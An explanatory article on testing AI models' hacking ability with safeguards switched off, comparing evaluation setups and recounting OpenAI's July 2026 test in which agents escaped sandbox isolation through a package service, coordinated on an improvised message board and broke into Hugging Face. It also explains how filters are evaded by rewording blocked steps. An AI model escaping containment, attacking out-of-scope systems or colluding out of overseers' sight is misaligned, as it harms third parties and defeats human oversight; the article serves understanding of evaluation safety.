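# Testing AI models' hacking ability with safety classifiers and refusals switched off

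## What is switched off in a maximum-capability cyber test, and what stays on?

A maximum-capability cyber test measures the most an AI model can do as a hacker when some or all of the protections around its public version are off. Developers run these tests themselves, bring in specialist firms, and open their models to government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It matters which protections are off and which stay on, because models under such tests have broken into real organisations. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported intrusions at three organisations.

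The public can use a model only with its production safeguards on. These are several layers of protection that limit access to the model's hacking ability. A tester can turn some of them off with a setting, but removing the others requires the developer to supply a different model.

### The layers around a public model

In refusal training, the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests, such as a request for a working attack on a named hospital's network. The tendency to decline comes from the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge of networks and code, rather than from a separate program that inspects requests. This makes refusal training the hardest layer to remove. The developer has to produce another version of the model, either one that refuses less often when the subject is hacking or a helpful-only model, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse. An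 outside tester depends on the developer to provide either version.

In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) tested refusals in a range of models with 1,849 prompts that sought help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model (one whose files anybody can download and run) gave a violating answer to 44% of them. The rate was below 16% for every closed frontier model tested and below 1% for the best two. It is uncertain how much of that gap is due to training, since a company that hosts its own model can also put filters in front of it. A developer can't simply train a model to refuse everything about hacking, because most people who ask for security help are defenders. Oathout and colleagues also count the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure.

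A safety classifier is a program separate from the model. It scans the model's input, output, or both, and blocks what it flags as dangerous. OpenAI's technical report on its July incident describes systems that stop dangerous cybersecurity tasks before they reach the model. Because the classifier is separate, a developer can switch it off for one test without changing the model. A developer can also allow outside testers to do this. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute, as a trusted testing partner, can disable the developers' filters.

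Testers replace, rather than remove, the software that turns a model into a product. This software includes the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's input, and the harness, which is the program that gives the model tools, such as a command line, and limits their use. Testers need some harness because the model cannot act without one. OpenAI uses the system prompt in Codex, its coding product, to encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. A system prompt can steer the model but cannot block an action. A harness can also block some actions, because the model cannot call a tool that the harness does not offer. OpenAI evaluates its research models with what it calls lightweight, generic system prompts.

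Another layer checks actions instead of conversation. OpenAI's auto-review for Codex sends any tool call that needs elevated permissions to a second model before the call runs, which blocks the action if it is risky or asks the user to confirm it. OpenAI recommends this mode to its customers, so presumably some of them work without it, and a tester can too.

Account monitoring tracks what a customer does across many sessions and lets the developer restrict that customer or cut them off, usually after the first suspicious requests have gone through. Developers can also grant extra access based on who the customer is. For example, security teams can apply to OpenAI's trusted access programme to use its models' hacking skills for defence. A test in the developer's own laboratory has no outside customer to monitor, so this layer is absent without anyone deciding to remove it.

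### One small test, from prompt to score

Suppose a laboratory has removed these layers and wants to know whether a model can break into a badly maintained web shop. The testers set up two virtual computers, one of which runs the order page of a fictional bakery. The page's login form has an old flaw, and a text file in the administrator's folder contains the flag, the words MARIGOLD 4471. This is a capture-the-flag task, in which the contestant has to break into a target and bring back a hidden piece of text. If the testers built a whole office network for the bakery, with mail servers and staff accounts, they would have a cyber range, a simulated network built to be attacked.

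The second computer is for the agent, a model that uses tools to work through many steps by itself. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US government agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, similarly defines an agent as a system that receives information from its environment and autonomously takes actions toward a specified goal. According to the guidance, an agent typically consists of at least one model and the software that gives it tools.

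In the prompt, the testers tell the agent that it is a security tester, give it the shop's address, ask for the flag and forbid attacks on anything else. The model replies with a command that scans the shop for open services. The harness runs the command and returns the output as text. The model reads the output, tries the login form, fails, tries something else, and continues for perhaps sixty rounds, until it submits an answer or uses up its token budget, the amount of text it may read and write. A grading program compares the answer with the flag. The testers repeat the run ten times because the model takes a different path each time. The model finds the flag in six of the ten runs, so it scores 60%. With a production classifier, the score might have been zero, because the testers ask for a break-in in the first message.

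Both computers sit in a sandbox. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that execute a model's actions and restrict their effect on the outside world. The sandbox is one part of the containment, the technical limits that keep a test from reaching systems outside it. Containment also includes rules about which network addresses the agent can access.

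Scope is the set of systems and methods that the testers meant the agent to use or attack. In the bakery test, it includes only one machine. Containment can be looser than scope. If the agent can also reach a server to download software, only its instructions and training keep it from attacking that server. The testers can't tell from the score whether it did, because the grading program compares two pieces of text. An agent that steals the flag from the testers' own files earns the same point as one that gets past the login form.

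Companies that hire human penetration testers to attack their systems agree on the scope with them in writing. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary on the summer's incidents, lists what such an agreement contains: targets, excluded systems, credentials, stop conditions, and a duty to report any contact with production data. It points out that these terms assume the environment will behave as both parties expect. A prompt can state the scope correctly while the test network is open to the internet. The US guidance therefore asks for both clear instructions about the task's bounds and a strict allowlist, which blocks network access to every destination not on it.

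The prompts in the reported tests were less complete than the bakery's. OpenAI (2026) reports, in a 4 August post on tests by outside partners, that AISI's prompt identified the simulated networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of bounds, but did not explain which uses of the open internet were allowed. Anthropic set no limits on where its models could look for the flag.

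### Capability and propensity, misuse and overreach

The bakery score measures capability, which is what the model can do, rather than propensity, which is what it tends to do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a success is conclusive evidence of an ability, so demonstrated abilities form a lower bound. A failure is much weaker evidence, because the model might have succeeded with better tools or more attempts. "Maximum capability" is therefore an aspiration. Testers raise the lower bound by removing whatever holds the model back, but they never quite establish the upper limit of what it can do.

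Measuring a model's propensity to do something takes different evidence from measuring its capability. If the agent gave up on the login form and attacked the software server in one of the ten bakery runs, that would prove that the model can do this. It would be poor evidence of how often the model would do it again, and even poorer evidence for the public version, which runs with a different prompt and harness. After the July incident, OpenAI built a separate evaluation of how readily a model compromises out-of-scope infrastructure while working on hacking tasks. In preliminary experiments, this propensity could fall to less than 1% of the baseline when the model ran with the production Codex harness and system prompt. That change doesn't remove the model's knowledge of how to attack a server. Refusal training also affects propensity, since a model that declines to write an attack may still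 be able to write it.

Misuse, in which a person deliberately uses the model to carry out an attack, also differs from overreach, in which the agent does something nobody asked it to do. NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish the two by whether the action was instructed. They call overreach a control incident, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures by which its operator defines the task or keeps humans in charge. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If an agent obeys orders that an attacker hid in a web page, the guidance treats the resulting actions as instructed, so the obedience does not count as the primary cause of a control incident. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by an executive of the security firm Mitiga,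 calls this a blind spot for companies that may become victims.

Capture-the-flag tasks are another hard case for the definition, because the operator has ordered an attack and the agent attacks the wrong target. Anthropic argues that its models acted in line with their task, which was designed to have them attack an external system. It considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the fit between what a model pursues and what its makers intend). But the American wording covers implicit policies as well as explicit ones, and no tester implicitly permits an attack on a stranger's database. On that reading, the Anthropic cases were overreach, although the testers bear much of the blame because they had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access.

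Anthropic and AISI both describe classifiers as a means of preventing misuse. In a test, an authorised tester gives the orders, so losing protection against malicious customers matters little in itself. OpenAI lists the production system prompt and auto-review among its controls against misaligned behaviour, so a test that drops them too loses protection against harmful actions the agent takes on its own initiative. The division is not clean, since a classifier that reads a dangerous command can block it whether it originated with the user or the agent. But a tester who only needs to remove the misuse filters has no obvious reason to remove the other controls.

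### Several configurations under one name

The tests that developers and AISI reported in 2026 differ in nearly every layer. The table compares them with the helpful-only model, which Anthropic sometimes uses in testing but did not use in the runs that led to its three incidents.

| Configuration | Refusal training | Classifiers and other checks | Instructions to the model | Internet access, as intended |
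|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, internal test | "Reduced cyber refusals" | No production classifiers, no auto-review | Lightweight generic system prompt in place of the deployed one | None directly; software packages through an internal service |
| Anthropic, tests with the firm Irregular | Safety training kept | No classifiers, no misuse monitoring | Told that it was in a simulation without internet; no limits on where to look | None |
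| AISI, cyber range | Apparently kept | Developers' cyber classifiers off | Networks in and out of scope named; use of the internet left open | Open, on purpose |
| Helpful-only model | Absent | Depends on the test | Depends on the test | Depends on the test |

All three reported tests ran without production classifiers, but they had little else in common. Only Anthropic is explicit about refusals. AISI refers in passing to "models with alignment training", which suggests that it tested the ordinary models without their filters. OpenAI's wording is the hardest to interpret. Its first statement mentions reduced cyber refusals but doesn't explain how the company reduced them. It could have used a version trained to refuse less, or the reduction could have come simply from removing the classifiers. OpenAI's later technical report adds that research workloads often lack production safeguards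 "such as safety classifiers and model training". Most of the activity in the July incident came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so there was no public version of that model for comparison.

OpenAI says only that its models ran in "reduced-safeguard configurations" in a test by Irregular, a firm that also tests for Anthropic. A reader told only that a model's safeguards were off therefore cannot tell whether it could still refuse requests, whether anything reviewed its actions, or whether it could reach the internet.

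With the production layers off, containment provides most of the protection for outsiders. Anthropic writes that running without the usual safeguards is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained, and OpenAI concludes that such research requires strong sandboxing and isolation. General security monitoring also stayed on at both OpenAI and AISI. At AISI it raised the alarm, although it wasn't designed to follow tests in real time. These settings date from the spring and summer of 2026, and some have changed since. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after its incident. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its evaluation work, with tighter control of internet access and real-time monitoring of each test.

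## Why do developers and institutes test without safeguards, and how does it change the score?

Testing without safeguards needs a good justification because it runs a model in a state in which nobody would release it. There are four main reasons to do it. A refusal conceals what the model could have done. Attackers can evade filters, and some will use models that have none. Developers must know what safeguards have to prevent before they can choose suitable ones. Network defenders also need warning. These reasons are not equally strong, and all of them depend on how much one can infer from the score.

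### A refusal counts as a failure

AISI tests models under what it calls "deliberately permissive conditions" to find out what they can do, including whether somebody could misuse them for cyberattacks. If a model refuses a task, the test doesn't show whether the model is able to do it. In the bakery test, an agent that refuses to touch the login form scores zero, the same as one that tries for sixty rounds and fails.

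Refusals can make a test greatly understate a model's hacking ability. Suppose a model solves a task in 30% of the runs where it tries, but refuses at random in 60% of all runs. It tries in only 40% of runs, so its score is 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%. A much weaker model that never refuses and solves the task in 12% of runs would get the same score.

Repeating the run recovers part of the difference. The refusing model fails any one run with probability 0.88, so it fails ten independent runs in a row with probability 0.88^10, about 28%, and succeeds at least once with probability 72%. Without refusals, the model fails a run with probability 0.7, so it succeeds at least once in ten with probability 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%. The refusing model needs 28 runs to reach 97%, which is affordable for a small task but expensive for a simulated network that takes an agent all day.

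Refusals may not be random, though. Suppose the laboratory has 100 tasks of this difficulty, and the model always refuses the same 60 and always attempts the other 40. The average score is still 12%. After ten runs at each task, the model has solved about 39 of them, compared with 97 for a model without refusals, and more runs can't take it past 40.

Testers could also discard the refused runs and calculate the success rate on the rest, which gives the correct 30% in this example. But this only works if the refused tasks are about as hard as the others. A model presumably refuses most often when a request looks most dangerous, and those are the tasks testers most want to know about. A model can also refuse partway through a long attack. If it had a 2% chance of refusing each step of a 32-step attack, it would get through all the steps without a refusal only 52% of the time (0.98^32).

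Refusals can reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts written to get around refusals. The older GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. If the models refused tasks at those rates in a test of hacking ability, Astra could score at most 8.5% and Sol at most 41%, by solving every task they accepted. Astra could then score lower than Sol even if it were the better hacker. Ordinary test tasks would probably provoke fewer refusals than jailbreak prompts do, so the distortion would be smaller but in the same direction. As developers get better at training models to refuse, tests with refusals left on become less informative about ability.

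Defenders also encounter high refusal rates across the leading models in their daily work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI now offers vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol. This version would be of little use unless refusals were hiding useful ability.

### Attackers with weaker safeguards, or none

The attackers testers worry about will try to get past the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak requests, but a determined attacker can send more than one.

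A classifier outside the model gets many chances to stop a long attack. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and the classifier blocks 5% of steps at random. The chance that every step gets through is 0.95^32, or 19%, so the classifier stops about four attacks in five. To let through only one attack in a hundred, it would have to block about 13% of steps.

This calculation assumes that one block ends the attack. If the attacker can reword a blocked step and try once more, with the same chance of being blocked, the filter effectively stops only 0.25% of steps, and 92% of attacks go through. The result therefore depends heavily on what the developer does after a block. OpenAI makes the model refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk, and it has given its monitoring systems more context to catch such users. An attacker who loses the account at the second suspicious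 request can't make the repeated attempts that the calculation allows.

An attacker who evades the safeguards gets some of the model's ability, and a maximum-capability test is meant to show what the attacker would have if the evasion succeeded completely. This worst case is useful to know, but it is a poor guide to what a typical attacker gets from a public product.

The reason for testing without safeguards is clearer in the case of theft, because a test with them on would show very little about what a thief could do with the model. The classifiers and account monitoring run on the developer's computers, so a thief who copies the model's weights (the numbers produced by training) avoids both. The stolen model still has its refusal training, but the thief can remove it by training the model further.

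Open-weight models give everyone the access that a thief would get by stealing a closed model's weights. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), cites reporting by AISI that open-weight models lag the best closed ones by four to six months. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* gives his conclusion that hacking ability comparable to Astra's will probably be available in open models during 2027. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, also found a lag in 2026 when they jointly assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model that trailed the leading American closed models in cyber capability.

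This seems to be the best argument about attackers, since it does not depend on anyone beating a filter or breaking into a laboratory. If the lag holds, a closed model's score without safeguards today predicts how capable a model anyone will be able to run without safeguards within a year. The prediction could be wrong, because the lag is estimated from past releases and a model that matches Astra on one test may not match it on others.

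### Choosing safeguards, and what the rules ask for

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the company's precautions according to the risks that a model presents (Fortune, 2026). Its highest level for hacking is "Critical". According to OpenAI, a model reaches that level if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it can develop, without human help, working zero-day exploits (attacks that use flaws the maintainers do not yet know about) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems in real use. The second is that it can devise and carry out new strategies for a complete attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

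Both conditions concern what the model can do, so OpenAI cannot tell whether they are met by testing a model that refuses the tasks. When preliminary evaluations of Astra could not rule out the Critical level, the company scaled up the robustness testing of its safeguards and security controls accordingly.

If a developer tested a model only with its safeguards on, good safeguards would produce a low score, which would make the model seem harmless and the safeguards unnecessary. Testing the model without safeguards avoids this circular reasoning.

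Testing a model with its safeguards off does not show whether those safeguards are good enough. Testers have to attack the protected model to find that out, and OpenAI describes a separate programme of internal and external jailbreak testing for this purpose. Developers deciding how strong safeguards should be therefore need both tests.

The published rules mostly follow the same logic. They use the word "elicitation" for drawing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and computing budget. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework asks for evaluations that approximate the full capability an adversary could extract, including with the strongest settings, the best available harness, and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. The 2025 editions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy told testers to assume that attackers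 might jailbreak the model or steal its weights, and therefore to test it without safety mechanisms that could obscure its abilities. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework was vaguer. It described equipping the model with suitable software and other additions, so that the test also covers the systems people are likely to build with it.

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its Safety and Security chapter of July 2025, signatories commit to drawing out a model's capabilities as well as the attackers relevant to each risk could. They also commit to giving evaluation teams adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. Companies revise their frameworks often, so the current wording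 may differ from the texts described here.

By these standards, testers should account for refusals as well as switch off the classifiers. A test that leaves the refusal training in place, as Anthropic's tests with Irregular did, can still be a good measurement, but the testers have to check how often the model declined.

### How much warning defenders get

In NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Haigh uses AISI's latest result to argue that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation in Britain. He considers it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves. He tells organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, to patch flaws within hours instead of days, and to take systems offline if they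 cannot patch or monitor them.

None of this advice is new, as Haigh acknowledges in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The test result adds urgency and gives security managers a number to show a board. It is hard to say how much this helps, because defenders also have evidence from real attacks. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

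The value of a warning also depends on when it arrives. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI launched the model in mid-November, and AISI published its findings on 1 December, about two weeks later. In April, AISI reported on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not generally available. On 30 April, Willison (2026) noted that AISI had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview, and that GPT-5.5 was already on general release. AISI's reports therefore gave defenders little or no head start on GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-5.5, although a warning about a closed model can still give them several months before open models catch up.

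Some tests help defenders more directly. OpenAI built the ExploitBench benchmark from 20 high-severity vulnerabilities, and during the test Astra found and exploited two zero-day flaws that nobody had planted. Fortune reports that OpenAI was disclosing both to the software's maintainers, who can then repair them. Such disclosures protect a network more than general advice to patch faster, but the test also produced working attacks on real software.

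### From chat questions to simulated companies

AISI has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. It first probed models through chat, then used capture-the-flag tasks, and later built cyber ranges, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In its first two years, AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems across several fields, including biology and chemistry. In 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks, and before April 2025 no model could complete an expert-level one. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at the expert level 73% of the time. AISI also estimates the length of task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months,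 according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

Single tasks test skills in isolation, but a real intrusion takes many steps across many machines. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Each model could read and write up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (another version saved during the model's development), which finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

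Ten runs per checkpoint are too few to establish that the rise from three successes to six reflects a doubling of ability. If both checkpoints had a true success rate near their 45% average, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. Results on AISI's other range at the time, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, are better evidence of improvement. The first checkpoint could not complete it, and the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

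The table shows the results alongside those from Zero Energy, the harder range that AISI introduced in December. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval, calculated from the counts alone, which shows the true success rates reasonably compatible with each result.

| Range | Model | Runs solved | Compatible success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
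| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

Long attacks also magnify small differences in the success rate per step. If all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard, a model that finishes 30% of its attempts would succeed at 96.3% of the individual steps, and one that finishes 60% would succeed at 98.4%. A gain of two percentage points per step can therefore double the final score, and an occasional refusal can halve it. This is a problem because AISI's two reports on the spring tests do not state whether the safeguards were off. The institute explicitly told Mythos Preview to attack and gave it network access.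 If some refusals or filters were still active, the model's ability was higher than its score.

### Zero Energy

AISI switched off the cyber safeguards for the December test and warns in the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results do not reflect performance in public deployment.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security. The network has three separately administered parts, for the company's offices, its management systems and its research. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for privileged administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that monitors each computer for attacks. The agents received only their objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research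 part and prove it by recovering the scrambled form of the administrator's password.

AISI's earlier ranges, including The Last Ones, contained a weak path planted for the model to find. Zero Energy had no deliberately planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Success on Zero Energy therefore shows that a model can discover a way in that the designers did not know about and had tried to prevent, rather than find and follow one that they had planted.

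GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded at the UK's hardest cyber test in all 12 runs. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model usage. The median run, which is more representative, took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. An unrelated infrastructure problem cut a twelfth run short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI observed the two Astra models forming hypotheses, designing experiments and building or repairing their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier cyber ranges.

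Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months on the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Two such models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's judgement that both models reach the Critical level. OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at its launch, and it is unclear how much AISI's pre-launch runs contributed to the decision. Still, a government check on a company's rating of its own product has some value.

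AISI listed many caveats to the result, including several conditions that made the task easier than it should have been. A misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they started in the position of an attacker who had already got inside. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Automated protection software was running, but no human or AI security team was watching for intruders and responding to them, so models were not penalised for conspicuous activity.

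Other features made the test harder than a real attack, or had no clear effect. The network was small, with no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that accumulate in most companies and give attackers an easy way in. It also had no cloud services, so the test did not cover a part of modern networks on which most organisations now depend. The goal was narrow, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Haigh suspects that the range was more secure than many live company networks. He also warns against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

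### A minimum for the model, a worst case for the product

AISI wants readers to treat its Zero Energy findings as "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). Even with the safeguards off, a better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could have improved the results.

AISI's earlier tests show how much the token limit can affect the score. To keep its estimates of task length comparable over the years, the institute gives every model a simple harness and only 2.5 million tokens per task. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks. Without it, the model also solved the sixth every time. When tokens are uncapped, success rates rise so high that AISI can no longer calculate a task length. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached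 100 million tokens. More tokens also add risk, because a longer run gives an agent more chances to stray out of scope, particularly if the task is impossible.

The score also depends on the choice of test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model posed a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The same model then succeeded in every run it completed on AISI's hardened range. The results are compatible, because the targets differed and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. But anyone who had taken Irregular's finding as the limit of the model's ability would have underestimated it.

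Irregular's scores also show that an easy test can hide a difference between models. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on Irregular's individual network-attack tasks and GPT-6 Astra averaged 100%, but on Zero Energy one of them solved nothing and the other solved everything.

GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve runs set a floor for what it can do on Zero Energy as AISI ran it, with the accidental head start and the missing Windows protection, but not on the network AISI had meant to build. According to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, the institute plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and to test models starting both outside and inside the network. A model that starts outside might fail at the first barrier, though it might also get through, given what these two models did once they were inside.

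A score from a test without safeguards probably overstates what an attacker could do with the public product. A criminal who rents GPT-6.2 Astra does not get the model that AISI tested. According to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, OpenAI says that the public version has stricter limits and that access to its cyber functions requires separate verification. The attacker would also have to get into the network, then avoid or act faster than anyone monitoring it. The median run on Zero Energy used 73 million tokens, and with production safeguards on, each suspicious command would have been another opportunity for a classifier to block it or for the developer to notice the account.

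The 12 out of 12 is not enough to work out the risk of the public version. That also requires knowing how often the safeguards fail during a long attack by someone trying to beat them, which cannot be read from a refusal rate on single requests. In the invented example, the same 5% filter stopped four in five attacks when the attacker had no second try, but fewer than one in ten when the attacker had one. The direct way to find out is to run the same range twice, once without the safeguards and once with a skilled attacker working against them. The difference between the two scores would measure how much protection the safeguards give, for as long as attackers have to use the public version.

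## What happened in OpenAI's test of July 2026?

In July 2026, agents from a maximum-capability test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. They reached the open internet on 8 July and Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. OpenAI discovered the connection to its test on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced that an unidentified AI system had attacked it.

### ExploitGym and its isolation

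The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Each task is a capture-the-flag exercise against one target program. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that the instructions name one flaw the agent must use and warn that any other route counts as a failure. The three investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the incident at OpenAI's offices.

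OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also available to customers. Others ran on an internal research model of comparable size, which OpenAI had trained to persist at a task and to collaborate with other agents. Only a few employees used the research model, which OpenAI at first described as pre-release. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, neither model was helpful-only, although OpenAI removed some details of the research model's training from their report.

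The agents' sandboxes had no direct internet access. The agents got software packages through Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own network and that could fetch files from the internet. They were therefore isolated only as long as they could not make Artifactory do anything other than supply packages. The agents also shared one copy of Artifactory, which does not hide one user's activity from another, so agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart could see traces of each other's work.

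### The warnings of June and early July

OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice the problem. In training runs in May, agents used the package service to leave each other messages and to reach the internet, and an internal team saw some of this. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the service. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted staff to a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

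The agents' activity continued for another week, and late on 4 July its volume crashed the package service. After an alert on 5 July, responders investigated again and found an administrator account that no employee had authorised. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a new copy with the known weak points blocked. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

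The decision on 27 June is easier to understand than the one on 7 July. In June, the responders had seen agents stray inside a research network during a test whose instructions were to hack. By 7 July, the company knew that agents had taken over the service that the isolation depended on. It repaired the flaws it had found and started new agents behind the same kind of barrier.

According to OpenAI, the responders on 27 June had noticed the message board, but the leaders of incident response did not yet know about it or understand why it mattered. The company says that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response.

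### From 8 to 13 July

The agents got out through previously unknown flaws in the package service, then entered Hugging Face using exposed credentials and weaknesses in how the platform handled datasets.

The repaired barrier soon failed. The first runs in the investigators' data began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, an agent reached a public website, the bug tracker of an open-source project. That evening, another agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help where other agents could find it. Three hours later, 53 agents had exchanged 1,188 messages on this improvised message board.

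On 9 July, agents took control of a computing environment that somebody else had rented from the cloud company Modal and used it as a more convenient connection to the internet. On 10 July, an agent found working credentials of Hugging Face users and posted them on the board. OpenAI counts 14 of these credentials, while Wijk and colleagues mention two.

At 04:38 on 11 July, a Hugging Face production server returned confidential data to an agent, including credentials for the production environment. At 16:07, an agent ran its own commands on one of these servers. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator access across several of Hugging Face's clusters (groups of servers managed together). The agents downloaded private benchmark data on 12 July and source code on 13 July. One agent also modified a private code repository and proposed a change to Hugging Face's software, but the change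 never went into use.

The attack lost most of its strength before any defender stopped it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment, including all the important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them, but could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. The damage was therefore limited partly by accident, since nobody at OpenAI yet knew about the attack.

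According to Hugging Face, the whole attack involved about 17,600 actions, most of which failed (Fortune, 2026). A human attacker would probably have given up on most of these routes, but hundreds of agents could keep trying variations and share the few that worked. Hugging Face dates the start of the attack to 9 July, two days before OpenAI's first confirmed entry into the production systems. Hugging Face may be counting the agents' preparations on outside services.

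### What the agents reached

The agents gained control of far more of Hugging Face than they had a use for. They also got into accounts at several other companies and, on 19 July, into parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

| Whose systems | What the agents reached | What they left untouched, as far as the companies found |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Ran code on 41 production workers (programs that process datasets); full control of at least one production server; four private code repositories; credentials for cloud accounts, the company's private network, its code and its internal messaging | Public models, datasets and software packages |
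| A customer of Modal | Full control of one rented environment | Modal's platform |
| An unnamed storage service | One user's account, where the agents kept files and stolen credentials | The service's own systems and its other data |
| Two further services | One account on each, which the agents only read | Both accounts played no part in the attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI | The package service and, on 19 July, a research cluster and 956 stored secrets | Customer data and products |

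Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets. Its later technical account, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), connects all five to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a similar benchmark. Five is a small number for an intruder with administrator access, which suggests that the agents were not looking for customer data in general. But the exposure was wider than those datasets, because the agents held credentials that gave access to much more and put some of the private material, at least part of it encrypted, in public repositories. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials whether or not the agents had used them.

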